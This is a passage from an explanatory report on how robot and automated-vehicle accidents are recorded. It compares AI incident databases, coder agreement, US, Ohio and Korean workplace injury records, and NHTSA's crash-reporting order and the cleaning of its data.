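These proportions don't apply to street accidents. Half of the collision bugs were in simulation software, and many may never have affected a real robot. The study excluded robots with closed code, such as Tesla's Optimus. It also favored bugs that developers had labeled and responded to, so the counts partly reflect where developers look for problems. A simulated arm passing through a table is easy to spot and film, but a sensor's failure to detect glass only in certain light may go unnoticed until a robot breaks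 something.

Some accidents would not appear in a code repository because they were not caused by software bugs. A bad decision by an operator, as in Coco's case, is one example, and a broken motor is another. If Serve's sensors all worked as designed but none could detect clean glass, there might be no faulty code in that case either. A taxonomy for field accidents would need extra categories for hardware, operators and the limits of sensors.

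Incident databases could still adopt the separate labels. For both Chicago crashes, the symptom would be a collision with a fixed object. The function at fault would be sensing for Serve and remote operation for Coco, each with an evidence grade because the company is the only source for it. The cause within the software or hardware would stay blank, which is more useful than a broad label because an investigator can see what to ask the company.

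### When does a robot count as AI?

Before choosing a category, people have to decide whether an accident belongs in an AI database. CSET lets users of its framework define AI for themselves. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions groups that might want to track harm from algorithms in general, only machine learning, or only generative AI.

The choice of definition strongly affects which factory robots a database includes. The welding arm that falls outside the OECD's definition follows an algorithm, so the broadest definition could include it, but a definition based on machine learning would exclude it because it learns nothing from data. An arm that uses a trained vision model to find parts in a bin would meet both the OECD's definition and the machine-learning one. A database limited to generative AI would include few factory robots of either kind.

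Factories have long relied mainly on programmed robot arms, so the narrower definitions leave out most of the robots that work near people. These definitions can also create false trends. Suppose robots injure 200 workers every year. If arms with trained vision cause 10 percent of the injuries in one year and 30 percent a few years later, because factories have bought more of them, the number of "AI incidents" triples from 20 to 60 even though the overall risk of injury has not changed.

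Delivery robots raise a different problem, because a person may be doing some of the driving. In April 2025, *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described Coco's robots in Los Angeles and Chicago as remotely piloted. By February 2026, Coco was launching a model that works autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). The robot that hit the shelter had a remote operator who made at least one decision about its route.

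Whether the crash passes AIID's test for a causal role depends on what that operator was doing, which Coco's statement leaves unclear. If the operator was steering by video and didn't see the glass, a remote-controlled cart with no AI could have had the same accident, and the entry arguably doesn't belong in the database. If the operator only approved a route and relied on the robot to stop for obstacles, the AI's failure to detect the glass contributed to the crash.

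AIM seems to use a looser test. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026) accepts that a hardware failure stranded the robot, but still calls the event an AI incident because the robot operates autonomously. By that reasoning, a flat tire that caused a robotaxi to crash could be an AI incident, but a broken gripper on a programmed factory arm could not, even if it crushed somebody's hand. The language model judged whether the machine used AI, but it would be more useful for engineers to know whether the AI contributed to the accident.

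The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a stranger entry on Tesla's factory automation. *Incident 30* describes how Tesla fell short of its target of 2,500 Model 3 cars a week and borrowed workers from Panasonic to help assemble batteries by hand. The database lists Tesla itself as the harmed party. Many of the entry's 28 press reports cover chief executive Elon Musk's admission that "excessive automation" had been his mistake.

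CSET's annotators and the software that applied MIT's labels classified this entry differently. In a note under CSET's second version, the annotators wrote that the delay and financial loss "cannot be linked to the performance of the robots" and attributed them to management's misallocation of resources. The software labeled AI as the main cause and, once again, "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. A researcher counting robot failures would therefore include or exclude this entry, with its 28 reports, depending on which column they used.

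CSET has the better argument, since buying too many robots is a business decision and the entry gives no sign that the robots used AI.

### How often do coders agree?

Even with fixed definitions, two careful people may label the same incident differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If *A* is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

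κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Correcting for chance agreement matters because coders can agree on most incidents simply because a category is rare. If two coders each independently label a random 5 percent of incidents as robot injuries, they will agree on about 90 percent of incidents, mostly because both answer no, but their kappa will be about zero.

Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement on injuries involving automated vehicles. Three people and a language model independently judged whether each incident in a sample involved the right kind of vehicle and the right kind of harm. The average kappa for whether an incident met both conditions was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between the model and a person. Each average comes from only three pairs, so the difference isn't evidence that the model codes better than people do. The team treats the exercise as a sanity check.

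The human coders agreed less about whether a vehicle counted as automated (0.67) than about whether someone had been hurt or something damaged (0.80). The first judgment was apparently harder, even though vehicles have a published scale of automation levels. Factory robots and humanoids have no equally familiar scale, so coders may well disagree about them more.

The model did worse than the people on the harm condition, with an average kappa of 0.51, but better on the combined judgment. This is probably because coders could answer true, false or indeterminate on each condition, and the team had told the model to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. If the model answers "indeterminate" where a person answers "false", they disagree on that condition, but both answers count as no in the combined judgment.

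Liao and colleagues reported a higher average kappa, 0.769, for their bug labels. Their annotators could read the error messages and the code that fixed each bug, which AIID's annotators can almost never do. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because kappa also depends on the number of categories and how common each one is.

Two coders whose kappa is in the range that Mengesha and colleagues found for human coders can reach almost the same count or very different ones. The table shows two invented pairs of coders who each judged 100 incidents, and both pairs have a kappa of 0.57.

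| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say it was a robot injury | 21 | 30 |
| Only coder A says so | 9 | 0 |
| Only coder B says so | 9 | 22 |
| Neither says so | 61 | 48 |
| **Coder A's total** | **30** | **30** |
| **Coder B's total** | **30** | **52** |

In the first pair, the disagreements cancel out, so both coders report 30 injuries, but they agree on only 21 of them. Someone studying the individual cases would get a different set from each coder. In the second pair, coder B uses a broader definition and reports 73 percent more injuries than coder A. Readers can't distinguish these situations from kappa alone, so a study that counts robot incidents should also publish each coder's total.

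A coder who consistently applies categories broadly distorts a trend less, since the same bias affects every year, but a change of coder can create a false trend. If an analyst used CSET's human labels up to June 2024 and a language model's labels after that, robot injuries could appear to jump from 30 to 52 in a year solely because of the change of coder.

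## What do workplace injury records show about industrial robots?

Workplace injury records cover robot accidents even if no journalist hears of them and nobody regards the machine as AI. They also go back much further than the AI incident databases. Robert Williams, whom Winfield and colleagues describe as probably the first person killed by an industrial robot, died at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. Studies of these records suggest that serious accidents tend to happen when someone is repairing, cleaning, adjusting or checking a robot. But how dangerous robots appear depends on how severe an injury must be to be recorded.

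### Four sets of records

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses the national census of fatal work injuries. Officials compile the census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, government files and news stories, and they usually seek two documents to confirm that a death was work-related. The census had no code for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

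Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, studied Severe Injury Reports, which employers file with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA requires employers to report within 24 hours any work accident that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They don't have to report a cut that is stitched in an emergency room if the worker then goes home.

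Ohio's state-run insurance system has a much lower threshold, because it pays for medical treatment even if the worker takes no time off. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the system's claims for robot-related terms, including misspellings such as "robto", and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers rated each case on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not". They discussed the uncertain ones and kept 1,076.

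*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) combines South Korean labor ministry statistics with accident investigation reports. It counts only injuries to operators and leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as hearing loss. It doesn't state how severe an injury had to be to count.

| Records | Robot cases | Type of robot | Most common harm |
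|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile | Death, usually with the worker caught in machinery |
| OSHA severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 stationary, 23 mobile | Finger amputations and fractures |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 stationary, 64 mobile, 75 unclear | Open wounds and bruises |
| Korean accidents, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | No breakdown | Crushing and collisions, most often injuring hands and fingers |

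Finger amputations stand out in the severe injury reports, but amputations were rare in the Ohio claims, where Suresh and colleagues grouped them with other diagnoses that had fewer than five cases each. About 85 percent of the Ohio claims involved no more than seven days off work. A fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts into a robot, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips.

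Injuries that never reach OSHA can still be costly. Falls, slips and trips accounted for almost 30 percent of the cost of the Ohio claims, at an average of $21,498 each.

How dangerous robots appear depends strongly on how severe an injury must be to enter the records. Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's list of industrial accidents for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Only one of the 1,076 Ohio claims was for death benefits. Neither proportion is the chance that a robot accident kills someone, because the two collections have different thresholds for including an injury.

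Counts of robot-related deaths can disagree. Winfield and colleagues cite an earlier figure from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, found only 41 over a period two years longer. The definition may explain the gap, since Layne excluded cases in which the victim's usual job involved a robot but the accident did not. Press reports can add errors. Fortune (2023) reported Layne's 41 deaths as occurring over 15 years instead of 26, which raises the yearly average from 1.6 to 2.7.

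### Who is missing from OSHA's reports?

OSHA estimates that the severe injury data cover only about half of US workers. The main reason is that the data exclude incidents in states with their own approved safety plans, according to OSHA's *Severe Injury Reports* page. Under these plans, 21 states, rather than OSHA, enforce workplace safety rules for private employers: Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Virginia, Washington and Wyoming. The data also exclude state and municipal employees in every state.

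(The National Safety Council's *OSHA Severe Injury Reports* counts 29 states in the data and 27 states with their own plans, which adds up to more than 50. Six of those plans cover only state and local government workers, so private employers there still report to federal OSHA.)

Michigan is a serious omission for studying robots. Layne found six robot-related deaths each in Michigan and Ohio, more than in any other state, and attributes the concentration largely to the car industry. The data can also cover one of a company's factories but not another. If a robot at Tesla's factory in Texas put a worker in hospital, the accident would belong in the data, but the same accident at its factory in Fremont, California, would not.

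The Ohio claims leave out workers at most very large employers, which insure themselves outside the state system and are likely to have many robots. Suresh and colleagues add that some workers never file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

Despite these gaps, Ohio's insurer recorded about eight robot-related claims a year that involved at least eight days off work. OSHA's data contain about ten robot accidents a year for half of the country's workforce. The two counts cover different periods, and a back injury can keep someone at home for weeks without a hospital admission. Still, the comparison suggests that OSHA's reports miss many serious injuries.

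### Jams, repairs and restarts

Descriptions of 24 of the 41 US deaths mention maintenance. Seventeen of those specify the work, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share of descriptions that mention maintenance rose from 42 percent in the first half of Layne's period to 73 percent in the second. The census gave officials more space for descriptions from 2011 onwards, so the rise doesn't show that maintenance became more dangerous.

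In South Korea, 43 percent of accidents happened during maintenance and 11 percent during installation or preparation. The other 46 percent happened while the robot was operating, but Lee and colleagues explain that these workers were typically doing something unusual, such as removing debris without properly stopping the machine. Similarly, Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, in which only about a fifth happened while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance.

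These jobs are dangerous partly because a robot that has stopped may still have power. For example, a robot may pause because a sensor is dirty. When a worker walks in and wipes the sensor, it sends the signal the program was waiting for, and the arm resumes its path with the worker beside it. OSHA's technical manual for inspectors describes an accident of this kind. Layne recounts the death of a worker who was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Another worker was standing on a robot, looking for tools, when the injection molding machine started its next cycle.

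The usual protection is lockout, in which workers cut off every source of energy and lock the switches so nobody can restart the machine before they finish. But some jobs require the robot to stay powered. To teach a robot a task, a programmer often stands near the arm and moves it from one position to the next with a handheld controller. OSHA's manual warns that a command to move left can send the arm to the programmer's right, depending on how the robot is mounted and where the programmer stands.

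For this work, the manual recommends a speed of no more than 250 millimeters per second. Besides giving people more time to get away, a low speed makes a collision much less violent, because the energy of a moving mass is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is the mass and *v* the speed. An arm moving at 2 meters per second has eight times the speed of one at 250 millimeters per second, and therefore 64 times the energy. The programmer should also have an enabling device, a switch that they must hold for the robot to move.

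Lockout would not prevent every injury, because the robot already had no power in 19 percent of the Ohio claims. Suresh and colleagues include injuries from lifting or pushing robotic equipment, which can strain a worker's back even when the power is off.

### What "unsafe behavior" leaves out

Of the four studies, only the Korean one counts how often workers were to blame. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents, or 64 percent, directly to "unsafe behaviors" and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. The most common type of unsafe behavior, "access to dangerous places or parts", accounts for 148 accidents.

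That label describes where the worker was, but not why the worker could get there while the robot was able to move. A fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens would prevent many such accidents, and a missing fence could just as well count as an unsafe condition. Relabeling all 148 accidents as unsafe conditions would reverse the finding, raising that category to 280 accidents, or 76 percent. This is an upper limit, because some workers climb over good fences or disable the switch on a gate.

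OSHA's manual lists possible causes for several typical accidents. The middle column below applies the Korean labels to three of them as an exercise.

| Accident | Likely Korean label | Faults in guarding or design that OSHA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A worker enters the area of a running robot, which pins the worker against a post | Access to a dangerous place | People could get past the guarding without stopping the robot, and the post created a place to be crushed |
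| Someone accidentally hits the power switch while a colleague services the arm | Random operation by others | The switch was too easy to hit, and the robot moved as soon as power returned |
| A worker cleans a sensor, and the robot restarts | Access to a dangerous place | The safeguards did not keep the robot stopped |

According to the manual, lockout may have been missing in the last two accidents, and overfamiliarity is the most common problem among people who program and maintain robots. But the manual also lists time pressure from employers as a separate hazard. Lee and colleagues likewise attribute entry into dangerous places to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines.

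The paper mainly recommends that companies consider operators' psychology and personal traits when they assess risks, but its own case studies point to the simpler problem of missing physical protection. In a factory that made smartphone camera modules, a worker loaded parts less than 2 meters from a robot with no physical barrier between them. The worker wore a helmet, goggles and earplugs, none of which protects the hands and fingers. These were the most commonly injured body parts in the Korean data, at 31 percent.

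Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures that they could only partly control. The Finnish study mentioned inattentive and forgetful operators, but it also found that inadequate safeguarding was a significant cause of robot accidents. An investigator who accepts "human error" as the full explanation may retrain one worker and leave others exposed to the same hazard.

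### Do these accidents appear in the AI Incident Database?

Searches of AIID for deaths caused by factory and warehouse robots found only three, in Germany, India and South Korea. None happened in the United States, so none can be among Layne's 41. The searches also found none of the five earlier and later US deaths that Layne describes individually, including those involving the laser-guided forklift and the injection molding machine. The searches didn't cover every entry, so they may have missed a US death, but AIID clearly has no readily searchable collection of such cases.

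The three deaths do not appear in any of the other studies either. The South Korean death happened in 2023, four years after the Korean data end. The news-based database and the injury records therefore have no known death in common, so we can't use the overlap between them to estimate how many deaths both have missed.

The serious factory accidents that made the news look much like those in the official records. The German victim was installing a robot, and the South Korean victim was inspecting one. According to the OECD, the engineer injured at Tesla's Texas factory was near a robot that someone had mistakenly left active during maintenance. Even these few cases would point an engineer toward the right kind of safeguard. But the news-based samples contain nothing like the strains, cuts and bruises that dominate the Ohio claims. None of the four injury studies has a category for humanoids,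 which appear repeatedly in the database searches.

Labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID) can obscure the resemblance. Its entry *Robot kills worker at German Volkswagen plant* has the machine-applied label "lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause, but a human annotator noted that there was "no AI linked to the robot" and that Volkswagen blamed human error. Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany* shows that a company spokesman announced this as an initial conclusion two days after the accident, while prosecutors were still considering whether to bring charges.

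The entry also has conflicting dates. Its main date is July 15, 2014, but the annotators put the accident in June 2015, which fits most of the press reports. The error may come from a Fortune article that the database dates to 2014. A researcher who used the main date to find the death in a German accident register would look in the wrong year.

Accounts of the South Korean case disagree about what the robot did. The AI Incident Database's *Stacking robot fatally crushes employee in South Korea* describes a robot that reportedly failed to tell a man from the boxes it was handling. A headline in The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) said that the robot "mistook him for a box of vegetables". But in a report carried by NBC Washington, a police official denied that the robot had confused a human with a box. Kim, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, reported that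 early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine.

These accounts suggest different remedies. Better object recognition might help if the robot misidentified the man. But if it was working as designed while he stood within reach, it is more useful to ask why it had power during an inspection, which neither "human error" nor "mistook him for a box" explains.

### What the injury records lack

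Injury records are better than most news reports for finding out which body part a robot injured, how long the worker was off work and sometimes what the worker was doing. They contain much less about the robot. The descriptions in Ohio's claims are one to three sentences long. In a third of the claims, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether the robot had power, and in 55 percent they couldn't tell whether it was in a cage.

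The robot's model is usually missing too. In the death census, officials deliberately remove brand names and other proprietary information from the descriptions. Suresh and colleagues recommend that injury reports include the model number. A safety agency could then notice that five accidents in five factories involved the same model of arm. None of the four studies reports which software a robot was running or what its sensors had detected, so they can't be used to tell a programming mistake from a failed sensor.

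Injury records also don't show how many hours workers were exposed to robots, so a falling count is hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but had no reliable employee counts to test this. Claims could also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots or because more large employers insured themselves.

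The studies don't separate robots that use AI from those that repeat a fixed path. The closest category is Ohio's "collaborative", a term that suggests modern arms designed to work beside people. It covers 76 percent of the claims, but that figure is weak evidence about the dangers of newer robots. The reviewers applied the label to tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding, which ordinary industrial arms also do. The claims also start in 2001, more than a decade before the earliest safety standards for collaborative arms that Suresh and colleagues mention.

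Some of these gaps would be easy to close. NIOSH complained in Claims Journal (2019) that there were no standard codes for robot-related injuries, so researchers had to write their own lists of search terms. Layne later suspected that searching for words such as "manipulator", which the Ohio team did include, would have found more deaths. According to Layne, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering a separate code for robots. A code would make cases easier to find, but it would not show why a particular robot moved.

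Detailed investigations can provide more information, but there are few of them. NIOSH and some states run a program that investigates selected deaths and injuries and recommends ways to prevent them. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes the program's work in Washington State on remote-controlled demolition robots. The recommendations include a radio-based system that warns people who come too close, and training operators to manage the power cable and reassess the danger zone as work proceeds. The death census and insurance claims would not normally contain enough detail to support such advice.

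### From fenced arms to mobile and humanoid robots

Sanders and colleagues found that stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. A fixed arm tends to trap a hand that reaches into it, whereas a vehicle can drive over a foot. A sensor designed to detect a whole person might miss a hand or foot, so the team calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

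Fences are of little use for a robot that has to move among people, but the lessons about restarts still apply. The worker crushed by the laser-guided forklift was clearing debris from a machine that could start again, like many of those killed by fixed arms. A delivery robot stuck on a curb might pose a similar but smaller hazard to a passerby who frees its wheel while it still has power.

If people and robots share a space, designers also need to know how hard a robot can hit someone without causing an injury. Little of this information exists, according to *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026). Most of the available data come from clinical experience or car crashes and mainly concern the head, neck and chest, whereas robots are more likely to injure hands and fingers. To help fill this gap, researchers struck pigs' front paws, as substitutes for human hands, with wedges, edges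 and sheets at three speeds and with five effective robot masses. The results can help to set speed limits, but a pig's paw only approximates a human hand. According to OSHA's manual, even a robot that can carry no more than 3 kilograms may be very dangerous in some applications. For example, a slow arm could be dangerous if it held a blade.

Training carries over less well to settings outside industry. Winfield and colleagues point out that operators of industrial robots take courses and are expected to follow strict safety rules, while robots in homes, hospitals and shopping malls meet children and other people with no preparation. A mall can't expect children to know lockout procedures, so its staff would have to keep visitors out of reach, or the robot would have to stop reliably when someone came close.

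A humanoid is harder to stop safely. A fixed arm usually stays where it is after an emergency stop, because brakes hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep moving to balance, so cutting its power can make it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The injury studies provide almost no evidence about that hazard, since nearly all the robots in them were bolted to the floor or ran on wheels.

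## What do compulsory crash reports on automated vehicles add?

Cruise reported its San Francisco crash under the Standing General Order. The order requires companies to report many crashes of automated vehicles to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which publishes the reports. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 2,450 distinct crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) in the reports since 2021. That is more incidents than the MIT tracker had classified from the whole AI Incident Database. But the companies write the reports themselves and may withhold the fields that would help most to explain a crash.

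### Who must report, and which crashes

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the vehicle makers, makers of driving systems and their software, and operators of ADS fleets that NHTSA has named. In 2026 there were 106 such companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Private owners and drivers don't have to report. The order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads, so it probably leaves out sidewalk delivery robots like the ones that hit the bus shelters in Chicago.

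Besides ADS, the order covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back just before impact. The vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. When a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the car behind swerves into a parked van, the robotaxi counts as involved if someone alleges that its braking contributed.

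A company must report a crash after receiving notice of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

An allegation is enough to require a report, so some reports describe events that few people would call a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026. The car was driving itself near a work zone when it ran over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two passengers later alleged that they had sought medical care. The record lists the event as a collision with a fixed object.

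The notice rule works well for ADS fleets, because their operators normally monitor every vehicle, but less well for privately owned cars with driver assistance. Consumer Reports (2026) drew NHTSA's attention to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when federal investigators called. Ford was already collecting data from its cars remotely, but it hadn't designed those programs to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to receive such data to be required to check it for crashes.

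NHTSA rejected this objection in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), replying that notice already includes information from any source. But a company that receives no information still has nothing to report. The average number of entries per event, *p*, is probably close to one for serious crashes involving automated driving systems, once duplicates are merged. For driver assistance, *p* depends on the carmaker's data connection to its cars. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

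### What changed in 2025

NHTSA first issued the order to 108 companies in June 2021 (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*). An amendment that August changed the filing website but not the reporting criteria (NHTSA, *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting*). The next amendment, in 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of an engaged system (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

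NHTSA loosened the order, effective June 16, 2025. Earlier that year, some people had expected the new administration to repeal it, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Type of crash | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Same, if one was involved | Within 5 days, if a vehicle struck one |
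| Airbag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Towed vehicle | Within 5 days | Within 5 days for ADS; no longer a trigger for driver assistance |
| Any other ADS crash with damage | Monthly, however small the damage | Monthly, if damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes, or send updates if they have learned nothing new. If two companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report.

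NHTSA justified dropping the one-day deadline by saying that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It expects the changes to cut yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. The agency's chief counsel also wanted to help industry, and said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the new policies would let manufacturers "develop faster".

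The last row of the table is the most important for studying how these vehicles fail. If a human driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it unless the crash meets one of the other criteria. NHTSA stopped requiring these reports because, in its experience, fender benders seldom reveal a defect, but it concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is standing still. A robotaxi that keeps stopping in awkward places could cause a series of such bumps that its operator never has to report. The new threshold also means that a fall in monthly reports after June 2025 wouldn't show that the vehicles had become safer.

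In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It asked the Office of Management and Budget, which has to approve federal paperwork, to extend the approval it gave in March 2023 by three years. The order itself runs until April 2028. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation, and according to Sidley the proposed rule may expand what companies have to report. The Dallas pothole report shows that companies were still filing in the fall of 2026.

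### What companies can withhold

Each month NHTSA publishes a file that gives, for each report, the company's name, the vehicle's model, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit, any injuries and a written narrative. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect people's privacy.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system is designed for, and the narrative. The version is one of the five facts needed for a causal account, and the narrative is often the only place a reader could find the others. The text stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on the request.

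For about a year, Tesla was the only ADS operator to redact every narrative, according to Electrek (2026), while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" from disclosure. In May 2026 it released the narratives of all 17 of its robotaxi crashes, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reported. Most of the redacted narratives favored the company, because the automated system wasn't at fault. A human driver typically hit or sideswiped the Tesla.

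Some of the narratives also change how a crash should be classified. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the crashes happened in Austin while a remote operator was driving the car. Without the narratives, a researcher would probably have counted both as failures of automated driving.

Tesla's reports on driver assistance can still omit details needed to understand a crash. In October 2025, two Model 3 cars stopped in freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes the company's reports, which state that driver assistance was verifiably in use but withhold all three fields that a company may claim as confidential. So the public can't learn from the reports why the cars stopped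 or whether both were running the same software.

There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of the reports confidential. A crash narrative might reveal to competitors how a system detects objects or plans its route, and federal law forbids NHTSA to release genuine trade secrets. NHTSA receives the full text, so redacting the public version doesn't prevent the agency from finding a defect.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA's instructions support narrow redaction, since they require companies to bracket the specific words in the narrative that they want to protect. It is hard to see why Tesla needed to bracket every word of every narrative when four other operators published theirs. Hiding a passage about how the software works is much easier to defend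 than hiding the fact that someone drove into a stopped car.

### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone can't show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the data are suitable for monitoring incidents but not for ranking companies. Jang therefore asks whether the crashes that do happen are the same kind that human drivers have, which can be studied without mileage.

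The first task was to find out how many crashes the files contain. Jang combined the reports filed under the old and new rules, up to August 2026, and reduced them in five steps:

| Step | Removed | Remaining | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADS filings | – | 3,773 | – |
| Keep the latest version of each report | 437 | 3,336 | Companies file updates as new versions |
| Keep reports that verify ADS use | 83 | 3,253 | The others may not involve an ADS |
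| Leave out parking lots | 222 | 3,031 | The study covers public roads |
| Merge reports on the same crash | 363 | 2,668 | Two companies often reported one crash |
| Check the narratives | 218 | 2,450 | Some describe events that don't belong |

Most of the merging relied on an incident number that NHTSA assigns to reports about the same event. It linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its parent, General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev. Jang found only five pairs that the number had not linked, and confirmed them from their narratives, which mention each other's report numbers.

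In the last step, 174 reports failed because their narratives indicated that the ADS was not driving at impact, 38 because they described something other than a crash, and 11 because the event took place on private property. These figures add up to more than 218 because a few reports failed two tests. In some of the 174, a person may have taken over during the final 30 seconds. The order counts such crashes, but Jang does not. The Dallas pothole report would probably have failed too, since Jang's instructions exclude suspected contacts that turn out to be potholes.

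Counting the raw filings would overstate the number of crashes by 54 percent. AIM also has duplicates, but nearly all of those in NHTSA's files can be removed using the report and incident numbers.

Jang then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each narrative a crash type from NHTSA's scheme for ordinary crashes. The data on human drivers come from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to the police. Those data end in 2024, so the comparison includes only 828 of the 2,450 ADS crashes. It therefore doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxis, which started carrying passengers in June 2025, or any crash reported under the new thresholds.

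Many of the 828 crashes were too minor for anyone to call the police, so comparing them all directly with human drivers' crashes would be unfair. Jang selected the more serious ones in two ways. One used an objective threshold of at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. The other used the language model to judge, under written rules, whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Jang claims a difference from human drivers only if it appears under both methods.

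### Driverless labels, tows and empty cars

Even after this cleaning, several fields can mislead a researcher who takes them literally. One records the type of driver or operator. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none", but Cruise always entered a remote operator. Selecting only the crashes marked "none" leaves 456, of which 455 are Waymo's. Adding the remote category gives 576 crashes, of which 121 belong to other companies. Neither selection is clearly right, because a remote operator may be driving the car or only watching it. Jang reports results for both.

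Tows are a poor guide to damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which a tow truck removed only the automated vehicle, and 159 in which it removed the other party's. Damage can't easily explain this imbalance, since usually another driver hits the automated vehicle while it is standing still. More likely, fleet operators tow any vehicle that can't resume driving itself, for instance because a bump has knocked a sensor out of alignment.

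This practice can create a false finding. If a tow of any vehicle counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of ADS crashes as of human-driven ones, and same-direction sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share. If only a tow of the other party's vehicle counts, no reversing crashes remain in the sample, and the ratio for sideswipes falls to 0.34. A tow also triggers a five-day report under the order, so a robotaxi with a misaligned sensor can end up in the same category as one with a crushed front.

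Injury figures need to be corrected for empty cars, because a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to get hurt. Fifty-two percent of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty. The form has no field for whether a vehicle was empty, but Jang identified these vehicles from the seat belt question, where companies can enter that there was no passenger.

| Crashes compared | Share with any injury |
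|---|---|
| Driverless, car empty | 13.8% |
| Driverless, car occupied | 43.8% |
| All driverless | 28.1% |
| Human drivers | 65.6% |

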